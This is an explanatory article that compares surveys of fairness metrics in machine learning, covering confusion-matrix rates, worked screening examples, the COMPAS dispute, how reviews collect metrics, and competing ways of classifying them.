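# Surveys of fairness metrics in machine learning: what they cover, how they classify, and what they leave out

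## What is a fairness metric?

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a model treats people, or groups of people, who differ in a trait such as sex, race or age. The model is usually a program that has learned from past records to predict something about new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a disease, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Researchers have proposed more than a hundred fairness metrics and written dozens of surveys that list and sort them. The surveys use different vocabularies, so the same formula often has different names in different surveys.

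### Scores, thresholds and decisions

A sensitive attribute, also called a protected attribute, is a trait along which someone assesses fairness. These traits often come from law. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, lists categories that United States law protects, including race, sex, religion and disability. Even when the attribute is left out of the data, other facts about a person give a model much of the same information. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) gives zip code as a possible stand-in for race, and occupation or working hours as stand-ins for gender. Comparing a model's treatment of two groups therefore requires knowing who belongs to which, even if the model never uses that information.

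The outcome is what is actually true or what later happens, such as whether the borrower repays. Most models first produce a score, an estimated probability that the outcome is positive. A threshold then turns the score into a yes-or-no decision, the prediction. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, follow one applicant through these steps. "Alice", from a set of 1,000 German credit records, is 22 and wants to borrow 1,567 marks for a television. The model gives her an 88% probability of being a good credit risk. This is above the threshold, so the prediction is "good", which matches the recorded outcome.

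The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a person are equally bad, the best threshold is the one that gives the fewest errors, which is one half if the scores are the true probabilities. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one will set a higher threshold. Metrics computed from the decisions are called threshold-dependent because they can change when the threshold changes, even if the scores stay the same.

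S stands for the sensitive attribute, Y for the outcome, R for the score and Ŷ for the prediction. Caton and Haas introduce the first three this way, but the letters vary between papers. *Classification* uses A for the sensitive attribute, while Verma and Rubin use G for the attribute and S for the score. Caton and Haas also switch to S for the score in their calibration formulas.

Setting predictions against outcomes gives four possible results, and the table that counts them is the confusion matrix:

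| | Outcome positive (Y = 1) | Outcome negative (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive (Ŷ = 1) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Predicted negative (Ŷ = 0) | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Most of the better-known metrics use rates calculated from this table. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model predicts to be positive, TP / (TP + FN). The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model predicts to be positive, FP / (FP + TN). The selection rate is the share of the whole group that gets a positive prediction. The base rate is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive, which doesn't depend on the model.

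A "positive" prediction is not always good for the person it describes. In hiring, it usually gets the person the job, so a false positive favours them. In criminal justice, it usually marks the person as dangerous, so a false positive harms them. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a model screens job applicants from two groups of 100 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified.

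| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified and rejected (FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and selected (FP) | 10 | 16 |
| Unqualified and rejected (TN) | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The selection rates are

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = (40 + 10) / 100 = 50%

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) = (16 + 16) / 100 = 32%

and the true positive rates are

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = 40 / 50 = 80%

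P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B) = 16 / 20 = 80%

The model looks unfair to group B when judged by selection rates, but perfectly fair when judged by true positive rates, since a qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group. Both calculations are correct. Unqualified applicants also have the same chance in either group, so the whole gap in selection rates comes from the difference in base rates.

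Which number deserves more weight depends largely on whether one trusts the "qualified" column. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) make this point about medicine in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. If the recorded outcomes represent the population fairly, it makes sense to compare how well the model predicts them in each group. If the records reflect old inequities, such as unequal access to care, a metric that treats them as the truth will reproduce those inequities, and a comparison that ignores the recorded outcomes is more suitable. No calculation on the four cells can determine which situation applies.

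Real data produce the same split. Verma and Rubin trained an ordinary classifier on the German credit records and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. It predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, yet it recognised 86% of the creditworthy applicants in both groups. Verma and Rubin explain the gap by the fact that more of the men had good credit, but this accounts for only a small part of it. The published rates imply that about 69% of the men and 65% of the women had good credit. The larger cause is the difference in false positive rates, since 70% of the men with bad credit were predicted to have good credit, against 55% of the women with bad credit. Even with equal base rates, the gap in selection would have been about five points. Verma and Rubin are therefore wrong to say that equal base rates make equal selection and equal true positive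 rates the same requirement, because the false positive rates would also have to match.

### Notions and metrics

Matos and colleagues define a fairness notion as something a model satisfies or fails to satisfy, and a fairness metric as a measure of how far the model does or does not discriminate, given some notion. For example, "the two groups should have equal selection rates" is a notion. The screening model fails this notion, and a metric measures by how much. One metric is the difference between the selection rates, which is 18 percentage points. Another is their ratio, which is 32 / 50, or 0.64.

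Hardly any real model meets a fairness notion exactly, so someone has to decide how large a departure to tolerate. *Classification* writes this tolerance as ε. One version lets the selection rates differ by at most ε, and another requires their ratio to be at least 1 − ε. The screening model's ratio is 0.64, so it fails the second version when ε = 0.2. That threshold resembles the "80 percent rule" from discussions of American discrimination law, although Matos and colleagues warn that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture that law.

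Whether a model passes a fairness metric can depend on how large a gap the evaluator tolerates. Verma and Rubin judge that their credit model fails equal selection, with rates of 81% and 75%. When they compare men and women with similar credit histories, loan amounts, employment and ages, the rates are 46% and 49%, and they call the difference minor and pass the model. They don't state a cutoff that would separate a six-point gap from a three-point one. Under the 80 percent rule, the first comparison would also have passed, since 75 / 81 is about 0.93. Readers can apply their own standard if they have both rates, but not if they have only the pass or fail result.

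Authors do not use the two terms consistently. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction under other names, between a continuous "fairness score" and a "fairness criterion" that requires the score to take a particular value. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which covers sequential decisions, a "fairness notion" is itself a function that returns zero for exact fairness and a negative number otherwise. By that convention, the screening model would get −0.18 for equal selection.

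This matters because surveys count their entries. For example, Caton and Haas list equal selection rates ("statistical parity") and the ratio of selection rates ("disparate impact") as two entries, though a list of notions could reasonably combine them. Totals from two surveys are comparable only if both split their entries in the same way.

### COMPAS and the growth of the field

Attempts to quantify fairness go back to the 1960s. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers on educational testing and employment proposed definitions of fairness, several of them similar to current ones, and found that some were incompatible with each other. According to Caton and Haas, this first wave ended without agreement on what fairness was or whether anyone should quantify it.

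Recent interest in fairness metrics grew around a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica described its analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had received such a score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

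Four months later, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Using ProPublica's own data, they asked instead whether a given rating meant the same thing for black and white defendants. It roughly did. Police later rearrested 29% of white and 35% of black defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, 53% and 56% of those rated medium risk, and 73% and 75% of those rated high risk. Overall rearrest rates were 39% for white and 52% for black defendants, and Flores and colleagues argued that this difference describes the defendants and the justice system, not a bias in the test. They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium scores with high ones.

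ProPublica's dataset also contained a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% when the cutoff date is corrected. The error changes the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffend, but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its argument. Correcting it therefore doesn't settle the central disagreement, which is about which rates should be equal. An imperfect score generally cannot equalise all of these rates when base rates differ this much between groups.

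The number of metrics grew after that. Caton and Haas plotted the papers in their reference list by year and saw a clear rise from 2016 and 2017. This is a rough gauge because it counts only the papers they chose to cite, and the timing does not prove that COMPAS caused the rise. Narayanan (2018), in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, argues that definitions vary because each is an attempt to make technical sense of a complex and shifting social idea, so choosing between them means choosing between values.

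Surveys followed because the literature had become hard to read. In early 2018, Verma and Rubin wrote that more than twenty notions of fairness had appeared in the preceding few years, with no clear agreement on when to use each one. The same year, in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) offered a catalogue to remedy the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The problem has not been fully solved. When Matos and colleagues sorted the metrics for medicine alone, they found twelve published fairness taxonomies, some of them in conflict, and added another.

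### Kinds of review

How much a survey can establish depends on how its authors found their material. In a narrative review, experts describe a field from what they know and have read. This format works well for explanation and can bring together ideas that no single search would find. But reviewers do not have to say how they searched or what they left out, and *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* (Bethiun, Ananth and colleagues, 2026) warns that their prior beliefs may then influence which studies they include and how much weight they give them. *Systematic and other reviews* raises the same concern. If a narrative review omits a metric, the omission does not show whether the metric is rare, useless or just unknown to the reviewers.

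A systematic review starts from a precise question, searches for all the evidence by a stated method, judges the quality of each study and combines the results into an answer. It would suit a question such as whether auditing hospital models with a certain metric leads to better care for the worse-off group. A scoping review also follows a stated search method and inclusion rules, but it maps a field. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, recommend scoping reviews for clarifying definitions, seeing what kinds of evidence exist and finding gaps. Scoping reviews do not usually include an assessment of study quality, which limits the recommendations they can support. A scoping review can report how many fairness metrics a literature contains and how that literature defines them, but not whether the metrics do any good.

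The counts in the scoping review by Matos and colleagues depend heavily on its rules for what to include. They searched five databases for papers from 2014 to 2024 and had 820 records to screen, of which only 19 met the criteria. They found the other 23, more than half of the final 42 papers, by following up references. From these papers they extracted 63 metrics. They excluded any notion that requires a counterfactual prediction, meaning an estimate of what the model would have decided had the person belonged to a different group, so the count of 63 does not show how common such notions are in medicine. Unlike most scoping reviews, this one also graded the metrics, from "recommended if" certain conditions hold down to "inadvisable". The grades rest on the team's qualitative judgement, and they call for simulations and real patient data to test it.

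## Which surveys are there, and how did they collect their metrics?

One of the earliest surveys in the recent literature is Žliobaitė's *A Survey on Measuring Indirect Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2015), published a year before the COMPAS dispute. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi point out in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) that most of its measures are variants of the group metrics in later lists. In 2018, Verma and Rubin surveyed fairness definitions and applied them to the German credit records. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, is much broader. It lists ten fairness definitions and also covers the sources of bias, the types of discrimination and the methods for reducing them.

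Caton and Haas also surveyed metrics together with methods for making models fairer. To help people choose a metric, Makhlouf and colleagues described 13 features of a situation that affect the choice, such as whether anyone can observe the true outcome and whether base rates differ between groups. They arranged their advice in a decision diagram.

Later surveys were often narrower. *A Clarification of the Nuances in the Fairness Metrics Landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) was an attempt to separate definitions that are easily confused. *What-Is and How-To for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) connected definitions to theories of justice, and *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) covered only intersectional fairness. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) treated fairness as a property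 that engineers specify, test and repair. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected methods for reducing bias and recorded which datasets and metrics researchers used to test them. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) was broad again, covering definitions, causes, remedies and effects on users.

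Health care has two recent surveys, *What Is Fair?* by Gao, Chou and colleagues (2025) and the scoping review by Matos and colleagues. Rabonato and Berton (2025) searched the ACM, IEEE and Springer databases for *A Systematic Review of Fairness in Machine Learning*. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) limited their search for *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* to work that handles both kinds of fairness at once.

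Publication dates can make a survey look more current than it is. Caton and Haas released their survey in 2020, but the journal version is from 2024. The survey by Hort and colleagues also appeared in a journal in 2024, but their last database search was in July 2022.

### What the surveys contain

The table compares six surveys. Matos and colleagues report their total number of metrics. For the other surveys, the total is the number of entries in the survey's list of definitions. A dash means the survey does not report a screened set of papers. "Non-binary" refers to outcomes or sensitive attributes with more than two values.

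| Survey | Year | Type | Papers | Metrics defined | Individual | Causal | Intersectional | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Rubin | 2018 | Narrative | – | 20 | Defined | Defined | Absent | Absent |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | 2020 | Narrative | – | 23 | Defined | Defined | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Kheya and colleagues | 2024 | Narrative | – | 15 | Defined | Defined | Mentioned | Absent |
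| Lenders and Oloo | 2024 | Scoping | 1,570 | 0 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Benítez-Peña and colleagues | 2026 | Systematic search | 16 | 5 | Defined | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Matos and colleagues | 2026 | Scoping | 42 | 63 | Defined | Mentioned | Defined | Defined |

*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024), the largest review by number of papers, maps the topics that researchers write about and defines no metrics. A review's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it contains about measurement.

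Some of the table's cells need explanation. Makhlouf and colleagues include intersectionality among their 13 features of a situation, but none of their 23 metrics measures it. Kheya and colleagues discuss it in a short paragraph without a formula. Matos and colleagues list a metric from the intersectional literature (differential fairness) and some metrics for time-to-event outcomes. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define four group criteria and several forms of individual fairness, one of which compares a person with a copy who differs only in the sensitive attribute. They call the copy "counterfactual" but use no causal model, so the table counts the measure as individual.

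The totals also depend on what each team accepts as a metric. "Fairness through unawareness" means that a model doesn't use the sensitive attribute. Verma and Rubin list it, as do Kheya and colleagues. Makhlouf and colleagues leave it out because nobody can tell from a model's predictions whether the model satisfies it. They also name several other causal notions in one sentence but don't count them among the 23.

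### Lists that come from earlier lists

Narrative surveys overlap heavily. All 15 definitions in the 2024 survey by Kheya and colleagues were among the 20 that Verma and Rubin published six years earlier. Verma and Rubin's list also includes 18 of the 23 definitions in the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues. Makhlouf and colleagues created two of the other five to complete a pattern in the existing definitions. For example, predictive parity compares groups among people with positive predictions, so they added "negative predictive parity" for people with negative ones.

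Because of this overlap, agreement among narrative surveys is weak evidence that their lists are complete. A metric that Verma and Rubin missed in 2018, or that someone proposed in 2020, could easily be missing from all of them. The overlap doesn't prove copying, since all three teams could have read the same original papers.

Hort and colleagues reported how much they took from earlier surveys. They began with the bias-reduction methods in four surveys: 24 from Mehrabi and colleagues, 30 from Pessach and Shmueli, 40 from Dunkelau and Leuschel, and 70 from Caton and Haas. After removing duplicates, they had 100 publications. Two rounds of database searching added 131 more, and following up references added 78, for a total of 309. They then wrote to each publication's corresponding author to check their descriptions, and the replies led them to add another 32.

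Earlier surveys supplied only 29% of the final 341 publications. A search of six databases, followed by reference checking, missed at least 32 relevant papers. It probably missed more, because only authors whose work was already in the collection could point out gaps. Google Scholar alone returned 8,738 results in the first search, and the team examined only the top 1,000.

### What search terms and inclusion rules remove

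"Bias" is a difficult search term in this literature because it also has a purely statistical meaning. Lenders and Oloo tried "bias in Machine Learning" and dropped it after it returned too many results. Soremekun and colleagues kept "bias" as a search term. Matos and colleagues excluded it, along with "parity" and "disparity", and instead required words for fairness, metrics, medicine and models in the title or abstract. Such a search could miss a hospital study that reports racial disparities in a model's error rates but never uses the word "fairness". These omissions may help explain why more than half of their papers came from reference lists.

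The search by Benítez-Peña and colleagues required a paper to contain a term for individual fairness and one of five terms for group fairness: "group fairness", "demographic parity", "statistical parity", "equalized odds" or "equal opportunity". The query left out "predictive parity" and "calibration", so a paper that weighed individual fairness against calibration would turn up only if it also used one of the five listed terms. The search therefore favoured papers on how individual fairness conflicts with equal selection rates or equal error rates over papers on how it conflicts with scores meaning the same thing in each group.

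The survey then excluded papers that mentioned both kinds of fairness without combining them in a method or an evaluation. Many of the retrieved papers mentioned both only as background. This left 16 works, nine of which have public code. The rule suits a survey of methods, but 16 works cannot show how common individual fairness is in the wider field.

Inclusion rules can also reproduce a field's habits. Hort and colleagues accepted only papers on classification with tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records), explaining that the existing literature concentrates on this task. This rule excluded metrics used only for text, images or rankings. A reader who sees mostly metrics for yes-or-no decisions cannot tell how much of that pattern comes from researchers and how much from the rule.

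The effect of the chosen field is clearest for individual fairness. Soremekun and colleagues name it among the most studied measures in software research, together with group and causal fairness. Matos and colleagues found only two individual metrics among 63 in medicine. The first result counts papers and the second counts metrics, but the contrast also has a practical reason. A software tester can feed a program two sentences that differ only in "man" and "woman" and see whether the output changes, without a record of true outcomes or a large sample. In medicine, it is much harder to decide which two patients are similar enough to deserve the same prediction.

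Soremekun and colleagues sometimes treat the effects of their search as facts about the field. They started from 420 papers, many of them from leading software engineering venues, and kept 164 after removing any that did not treat fairness as part of software engineering. They then concluded that software engineering and data-focused venues dominate the subject, with about 48% of the papers, but their selection made such a result likely. Some of their percentages also conflict. They attribute 9.8% of the papers to the fairness conference FAccT, but only 6.3% to all fairness-focused venues combined.

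A survey of one domain may include metrics that weren't designed for it. Only 19 of the 63 metrics in the survey by Matos and colleagues were designed for health care, and almost half of its 42 papers came from AI research. The total also depends on how they merged metrics. They renamed the "discrimination index" to reflect how researchers computed it, which was as the difference between groups in F1 score, a common summary of classification accuracy. When a paper proposed a family of metrics, they recorded only representative examples.

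### Fifteen years of research in 1,570 papers

Lenders and Oloo offer the widest view of what the field has studied. They searched Web of Science, the legal database HeinOnline, and the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of computing. They found 6,027 papers, screened them mainly by title, and labelled the remaining 1,570 by domain, demographic group and technology.

Most of the papers are general, but the share focused on a particular domain rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Health, criminal justice, the courts and employment received the most attention. Only 12 papers dealt with policing and three with insurance, although insurers have long based prices on predictions about people.

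Even fewer papers focused on a particular group. About 10% of the 2023 papers did, and the group was usually defined by race or gender. The first two papers on intersectional groups appeared in 2019, and another 18 followed in 2022 and 2023. Over the whole period, only eight papers focused on disabled people.

Lenders and Oloo describe work on recruitment by Buyl and colleagues, who point out that disabilities differ in how they interact with hiring software. An applicant with impaired vision may need more time for an online test, one with a history of illness may have gaps in their CV, and one with a speech impairment may get a poor rating from software that analyses video interviews. A single selection rate for "disabled applicants" would average over these problems and could hide each one.

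Classification was the most common technology throughout, though its share fell from about 64% of papers in 2018 to 46% in 2023. The remaining papers include general discussions, so not all of them are about other tasks. Only seven papers dealt with regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as income, and 13 dealt with generative AI, a count that is now the most outdated figure in the review.

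Some of the neglected tasks need a different concept of fairness, not just a different formula. Lenders and Oloo give the example of software that sharpens blurred photographs, which has turned low-resolution images of black people into images of white people. A fair hiring decision is usually supposed to be independent of race, but a fair reconstruction has to preserve the person's apparent race, which is ambiguous and hard to estimate from an image.

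The United States appears in the title or abstract of 82 papers and Europe in 60, but China appears in only nine, India in seven and Africa as a region in three. All places together have 224 mentions, so at most about one paper in seven names any location. Authors at institutions in Africa, Asia, South America and the Caribbean wrote about 5% of the papers in the early years, and their share had grown noticeably by 2023.

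One of the reviewed studies, by Ehsan and colleagues, describes a problem that an audit comparing groups of students within Britain would have missed. When Covid-19 prevented A-level exams, a British algorithm predicted students' grades partly from mock exams and their school's past results. Schools in Bangladesh also teach A-levels, but mock exams are not normally part of the curriculum there, so students had to sit hastily arranged tests. Many schools had no digital records of past results, and the algorithm used international averages that were lower than what those schools had achieved.

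The labelling rules make some of these topics look rarer than they are. Lenders and Oloo did not label a paper "criminal justice" just because it tested a method on COMPAS data, or "race" just because it used race as the sensitive attribute. Their figures therefore show how often a topic was a paper's main concern, not how often a paper calculated a metric for it. They worked from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed an intersectional analysis that appeared only in the body of a paper. Their general search terms left out words such as "clustering" and "speech recognition", which probably raised the share of classification papers. International databases may not cover regional journals well, which would also distort the figures for geography. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 82 papers to three.

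### What surveys say about earlier surveys

Authors usually justify a new survey by explaining what earlier ones lacked. Makhlouf and colleagues give the most detailed account. They note that Žliobaitė had a category for individual measures but omitted fairness through awareness, the influential definition that requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Berk and colleagues, writing about criminal justice, covered only group metrics computed from the confusion matrix, and Friedler and colleagues also covered only group fairness. Several surveys left out causal definitions. However, Makhlouf and colleagues call Mitchell and colleagues' list exhaustive for both group and individual notions.

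Makhlouf and colleagues mainly criticize earlier surveys for not explaining which metric suits which situation. They say, for instance, that Verma and Rubin showed how to calculate each definition but not when to use it, which is a fair description of that paper. But they overstate the gap when they write that no survey had specifically addressed the question. A page later, they credit Gajane and Pechenizkiy with discussing the suitability of several definitions from the standpoint of distributive justice.

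Other teams found different gaps in much the same literature. Soremekun and colleagues found earlier surveys too specialised, because each was limited to a domain, a sensitive attribute or a type of metric. Hort and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically examined how researchers test methods for reducing bias. The closest earlier survey, by Pessach and Shmueli, had listed datasets and metrics for only 27 methods. Matos and colleagues wrote that reviews rarely focused on clinical prediction or assessed the metrics critically. Benítez-Peña and colleagues wrote that no review had systematically analysed methods for balancing group and individual fairness.

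In each case, the missing topic is the one that the new survey covers. Kheya and colleagues provide an extreme example in a table that checks 22 earlier surveys against eight topics. Only their own survey covers all eight. They mark one topic, biased models in different sectors, as missing from all 22 earlier surveys, even though three of those are devoted to health care. A more useful result in the table, which they don't discuss, is that all 22 surveys cover ways of reducing bias but only 13 define fairness. A reader looking for metrics could therefore open a survey of "fairness" and find mainly ways of reducing bias.

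Gaps that surveys find in the literature are better evidence of missing research than complaints about rival surveys. Soremekun et al., Lenders and Oloo, and Matos et al. searched different collections for different purposes, and all three found little work on intersectional fairness. This shortage appears in software engineering, in medicine and across the field as a whole, so no single choice of search terms or inclusion rules can explain it.

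## How do the surveys sort metrics into families?

Surveys can put the same metric in different families because they sort by different principles. For example, Caton and Haas classify counterfactual fairness as an individual metric, while Hort and colleagues classify it as a causal one. Between them, the surveys use six principles: the form of the measure, the information it needs, the kind of statistical independence it requires, the people it compares, how it treats existing inequality, and its place in a formal model.

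### The form of the measure

Žliobaitė's 2015 survey sorts metrics into four classes. Statistical tests test only whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would usually produce. Absolute measures quantify the size of the gap, and conditional measures quantify the part of the gap that legitimate differences between people cannot explain. Structural measures quantify the share of people affected by discrimination. Žliobaitė presents these as different aspects of one problem, in roughly the order researchers took them up.

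The screening model from the first section selected 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, an absolute gap of 18 points. The usual test for two proportions divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.50 − 0.32) / √(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 2.63

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. With the same rates but only 50 people in each group, the absolute gap would still be 18 points, but z would fall to 1.86, below the 1.96 that the common 5% standard requires.

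A conditional measure can give a third result. Suppose "qualified" means holding a licence that the job requires. The model selects 80% of licensed applicants in both groups and 20% of unlicensed ones in both, so the unexplained gap is zero. These totals aren't enough to calculate a structural measure, which requires a decision about each person.

Žliobaitė warns that a statistically significant result may still be trivial, and that a small sample can hide real discrimination. But the survey goes too far when it treats a significant gap as proof of discrimination. Conditional measures exist because a real gap can have a legitimate explanation, such as the licence here.

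This scheme barely covers error rates. Among Žliobaitė's absolute measures, only "balanced residuals" compares a model's predictions with what actually happened. The others describe how decisions or recorded outcomes differ between groups.

Later surveys generally stopped treating statistical tests as a separate family. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues for bringing that family back. Auditors who compare a single number with a fixed cutoff raise false alarms in small groups, where the number is mostly noise, and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead adapts the test to the size of the group and identifies which groups are too small to support any conclusion.

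### The information a metric needs

Verma and Rubin divide their 20 definitions into 13 statistical, three individual and four causal ones. They group the statistical ones by the data each requires: predictions alone, predictions with actual outcomes, or scores with actual outcomes. Hort and colleagues extend this idea to six families, which cover 109 different metrics from the experiments they reviewed.

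| Family in Hort and colleagues | What the calculation needs | Example | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the dataset | Recorded outcomes | Difference in base rates | 13 or fewer |
| Predicted outcome | Decisions | Statistical parity | 22 |
| Predicted and actual outcomes | Decisions and outcomes | Equal opportunity | 31 |
| Predicted probabilities and actual outcomes | Scores and outcomes | Calibration | 13 or fewer |
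| Similarity | A rule for who counts as similar | Causal discrimination | 13 or fewer |
| Causal reasoning | A causal model | Counterfactual fairness | 27 |

This scheme is the most practical, because an auditor can use it to see which metrics the available data allow. A journalist who knows only a bank's decisions and the applicants' sex can check statistical parity but not equal opportunity. Even the bank has trouble measuring equal opportunity, since it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

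The first two families often use the same formula, one on recorded outcomes and the other on predictions. Keeping them separate helps show whether a model has widened an existing gap between groups, as when the gap is 10 points in the records and 18 in the predictions.

Hort and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They put "strong pairwise demographic parity" in the family that needs scores and actual outcomes, but its formula averages the gap in selection rates over all thresholds and doesn't use actual outcomes. They also file mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group, under causal reasoning. They arrive at it through indirect discrimination, which researchers can model with causal graphs, but the calculation needs only the frequency of each prediction in each group. Žliobaitė had listed mutual information as an absolute measure.

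Verma and Rubin's classification has a similar misfit. They place conditional statistical parity among the definitions that need only predictions, although it also requires a list of legitimate factors, such as credit history, and each applicant's values for those factors.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Caton and Haas describe three conditions in terms of the score R, the sensitive attribute S and the outcome Y. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

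Independence: R ⊥ S

Separation: R ⊥ S | Y

Sufficiency: Y ⊥ S | R

Independence means that knowing a person's group gives no information about their score. Separation means that this holds among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency means that once the score is known, the group gives no further information about the outcome. The scheme is useful because it reduces a long list of formulas to three criteria, according to what the comparison holds fixed.

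Caton and Haas match each condition to a family of group metrics. Independence goes with "parity-based" metrics such as statistical parity, separation with "confusion matrix-based" metrics such as equalized odds, and sufficiency with "calibration-based" metrics. The pairing for separation doesn't work, because a confusion matrix provides the rates used for both separation and sufficiency. Separation uses rates among people with the same outcome, such as the true positive rate, while sufficiency uses rates among people with the same prediction, such as the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

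In the screening model, the column rates are 80% and 20% in both groups, but the row rates differ. Of the selected applicants, 40 of 50 in group A are qualified (80%), compared with 16 of 32 in group B (50%). The decisions therefore meet separation but fail sufficiency.

Caton and Haas put "conditional use accuracy equality" in the family they associate with separation, although it requires groups to have equal positive and negative predictive values, which is a form of sufficiency. They put overall accuracy in the same family, although equal accuracy is not equivalent to independence, separation or sufficiency. They assign no condition to "balance for the positive class", a weaker form of separation that requires people with a positive outcome to have the same average score in every group.

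The surveys also differ on whether the conditions apply to the score or to the decision. *Fairness Metrics Ontology* (McGuinness, Powers and colleagues, 2022), a machine-readable dictionary of metrics, writes all three with the prediction Ŷ in place of the score R. This choice can change whether a model meets a condition. Suppose that half of group A has a score of 0.9 and half has 0.6, that everyone in group B has 0.6, and that each score is the true probability of a positive outcome. The scores meet sufficiency as Caton and Haas define it. With a threshold of one half, everyone gets a positive prediction, which is correct for 75% of group A but only 60% of group B, so the decisions fail sufficiency as *Fairness Metrics Ontology* defines it.

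### The people compared

Most surveys separate group metrics from individual ones. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives an example with six loan applicants. Applicants 1, 2 and 3 belong to one group, and 4, 5 and 6 to another. All except 1 and 4 meet an essential requirement for the loan. If the lender accepts 1, 2, 5 and 6, it accepts two thirds of each group, so group fairness holds. Individual fairness does not, because applicants 2 and 3 both meet the requirement but only 2 gets a loan. Accepting 2, 3, 5 and 6 would satisfy both.

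Mendez and Kampik also state, as a formal result, that group fairness prevents envy between people who differ only in the protected attribute. Their own example contradicts this if everyone wants the loan. Applicants 1 and 4 differ only in their group, but under the first set of decisions only applicant 1 gets a loan, even though the groups' acceptance rates are equal. Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee that a lender treats any particular pair of people alike.

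Subgroup metrics lie between the two, comparing combinations such as young women and older men. Caton and Haas count these comparisons as group fairness. Confusingly, they call a comparison of women with men "within group" and one of young women with black men "between group". The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five ethnic categories and four age bands make 40 subgroups, which average only 25 people each in a dataset of 1,000 records, so Ferrara's warning about small groups applies.

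Some metrics classified as "individual" don't compare similar people. Caton and Haas, for example, include the generalized entropy index in their individual family. The index measures how unevenly a model's errors benefit or harm people across the whole population. Its formula doesn't use the sensitive attribute, so shuffling everyone's race or sex wouldn't change the result.

Counterfactual fairness and causal discrimination both compare a person with an altered version of the same person. To check for causal discrimination in the decision on Alice, the loan applicant from Verma and Rubin's credit data, an auditor changes "female" to "male" in her record, leaves everything else the same and sees whether the decision changes. Counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model of how her job or credit history might have differed had she been a man, and the auditor changes those entries too.

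Surveys disagree about where counterfactual fairness belongs because they sort metrics by different principles. It counts as individual when metrics are sorted by who is compared, and as causal when they are sorted by the information they require. The common list of "group, individual and causal" metrics mixes these two principles, so a metric can fit under two of its headings.

### Existing inequality

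*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, sorts metrics into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" by how they handle bias that existed before the model.

Suppose a new screening model copies the "qualified" column exactly, selecting 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. It makes no errors, so true positive rates and false positive rates are equal across the groups, and every selected applicant is qualified. But the gap in selection rates has grown from 18 points to 30. If the column reflects past discrimination, the model reproduces all of it and still passes all three error-based metrics. A metric is bias-preserving in this sense if an exact copy of the records always passes it. Statistical parity is not bias-preserving, because the copy passes only when the groups already have equal base rates.

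Žliobaitė described the same problem in 2015 for balanced residuals, a measure that compares the average prediction error of each group. A model that perfectly predicts discriminatory records makes no errors, so the measure shows no discrimination.

The distinction doesn't match the division into three independence conditions. Equalized odds falls under separation and calibration under sufficiency, but both take recorded outcomes as their standard. Someone who switches from one to the other because the records are unfair is still relying on those records.

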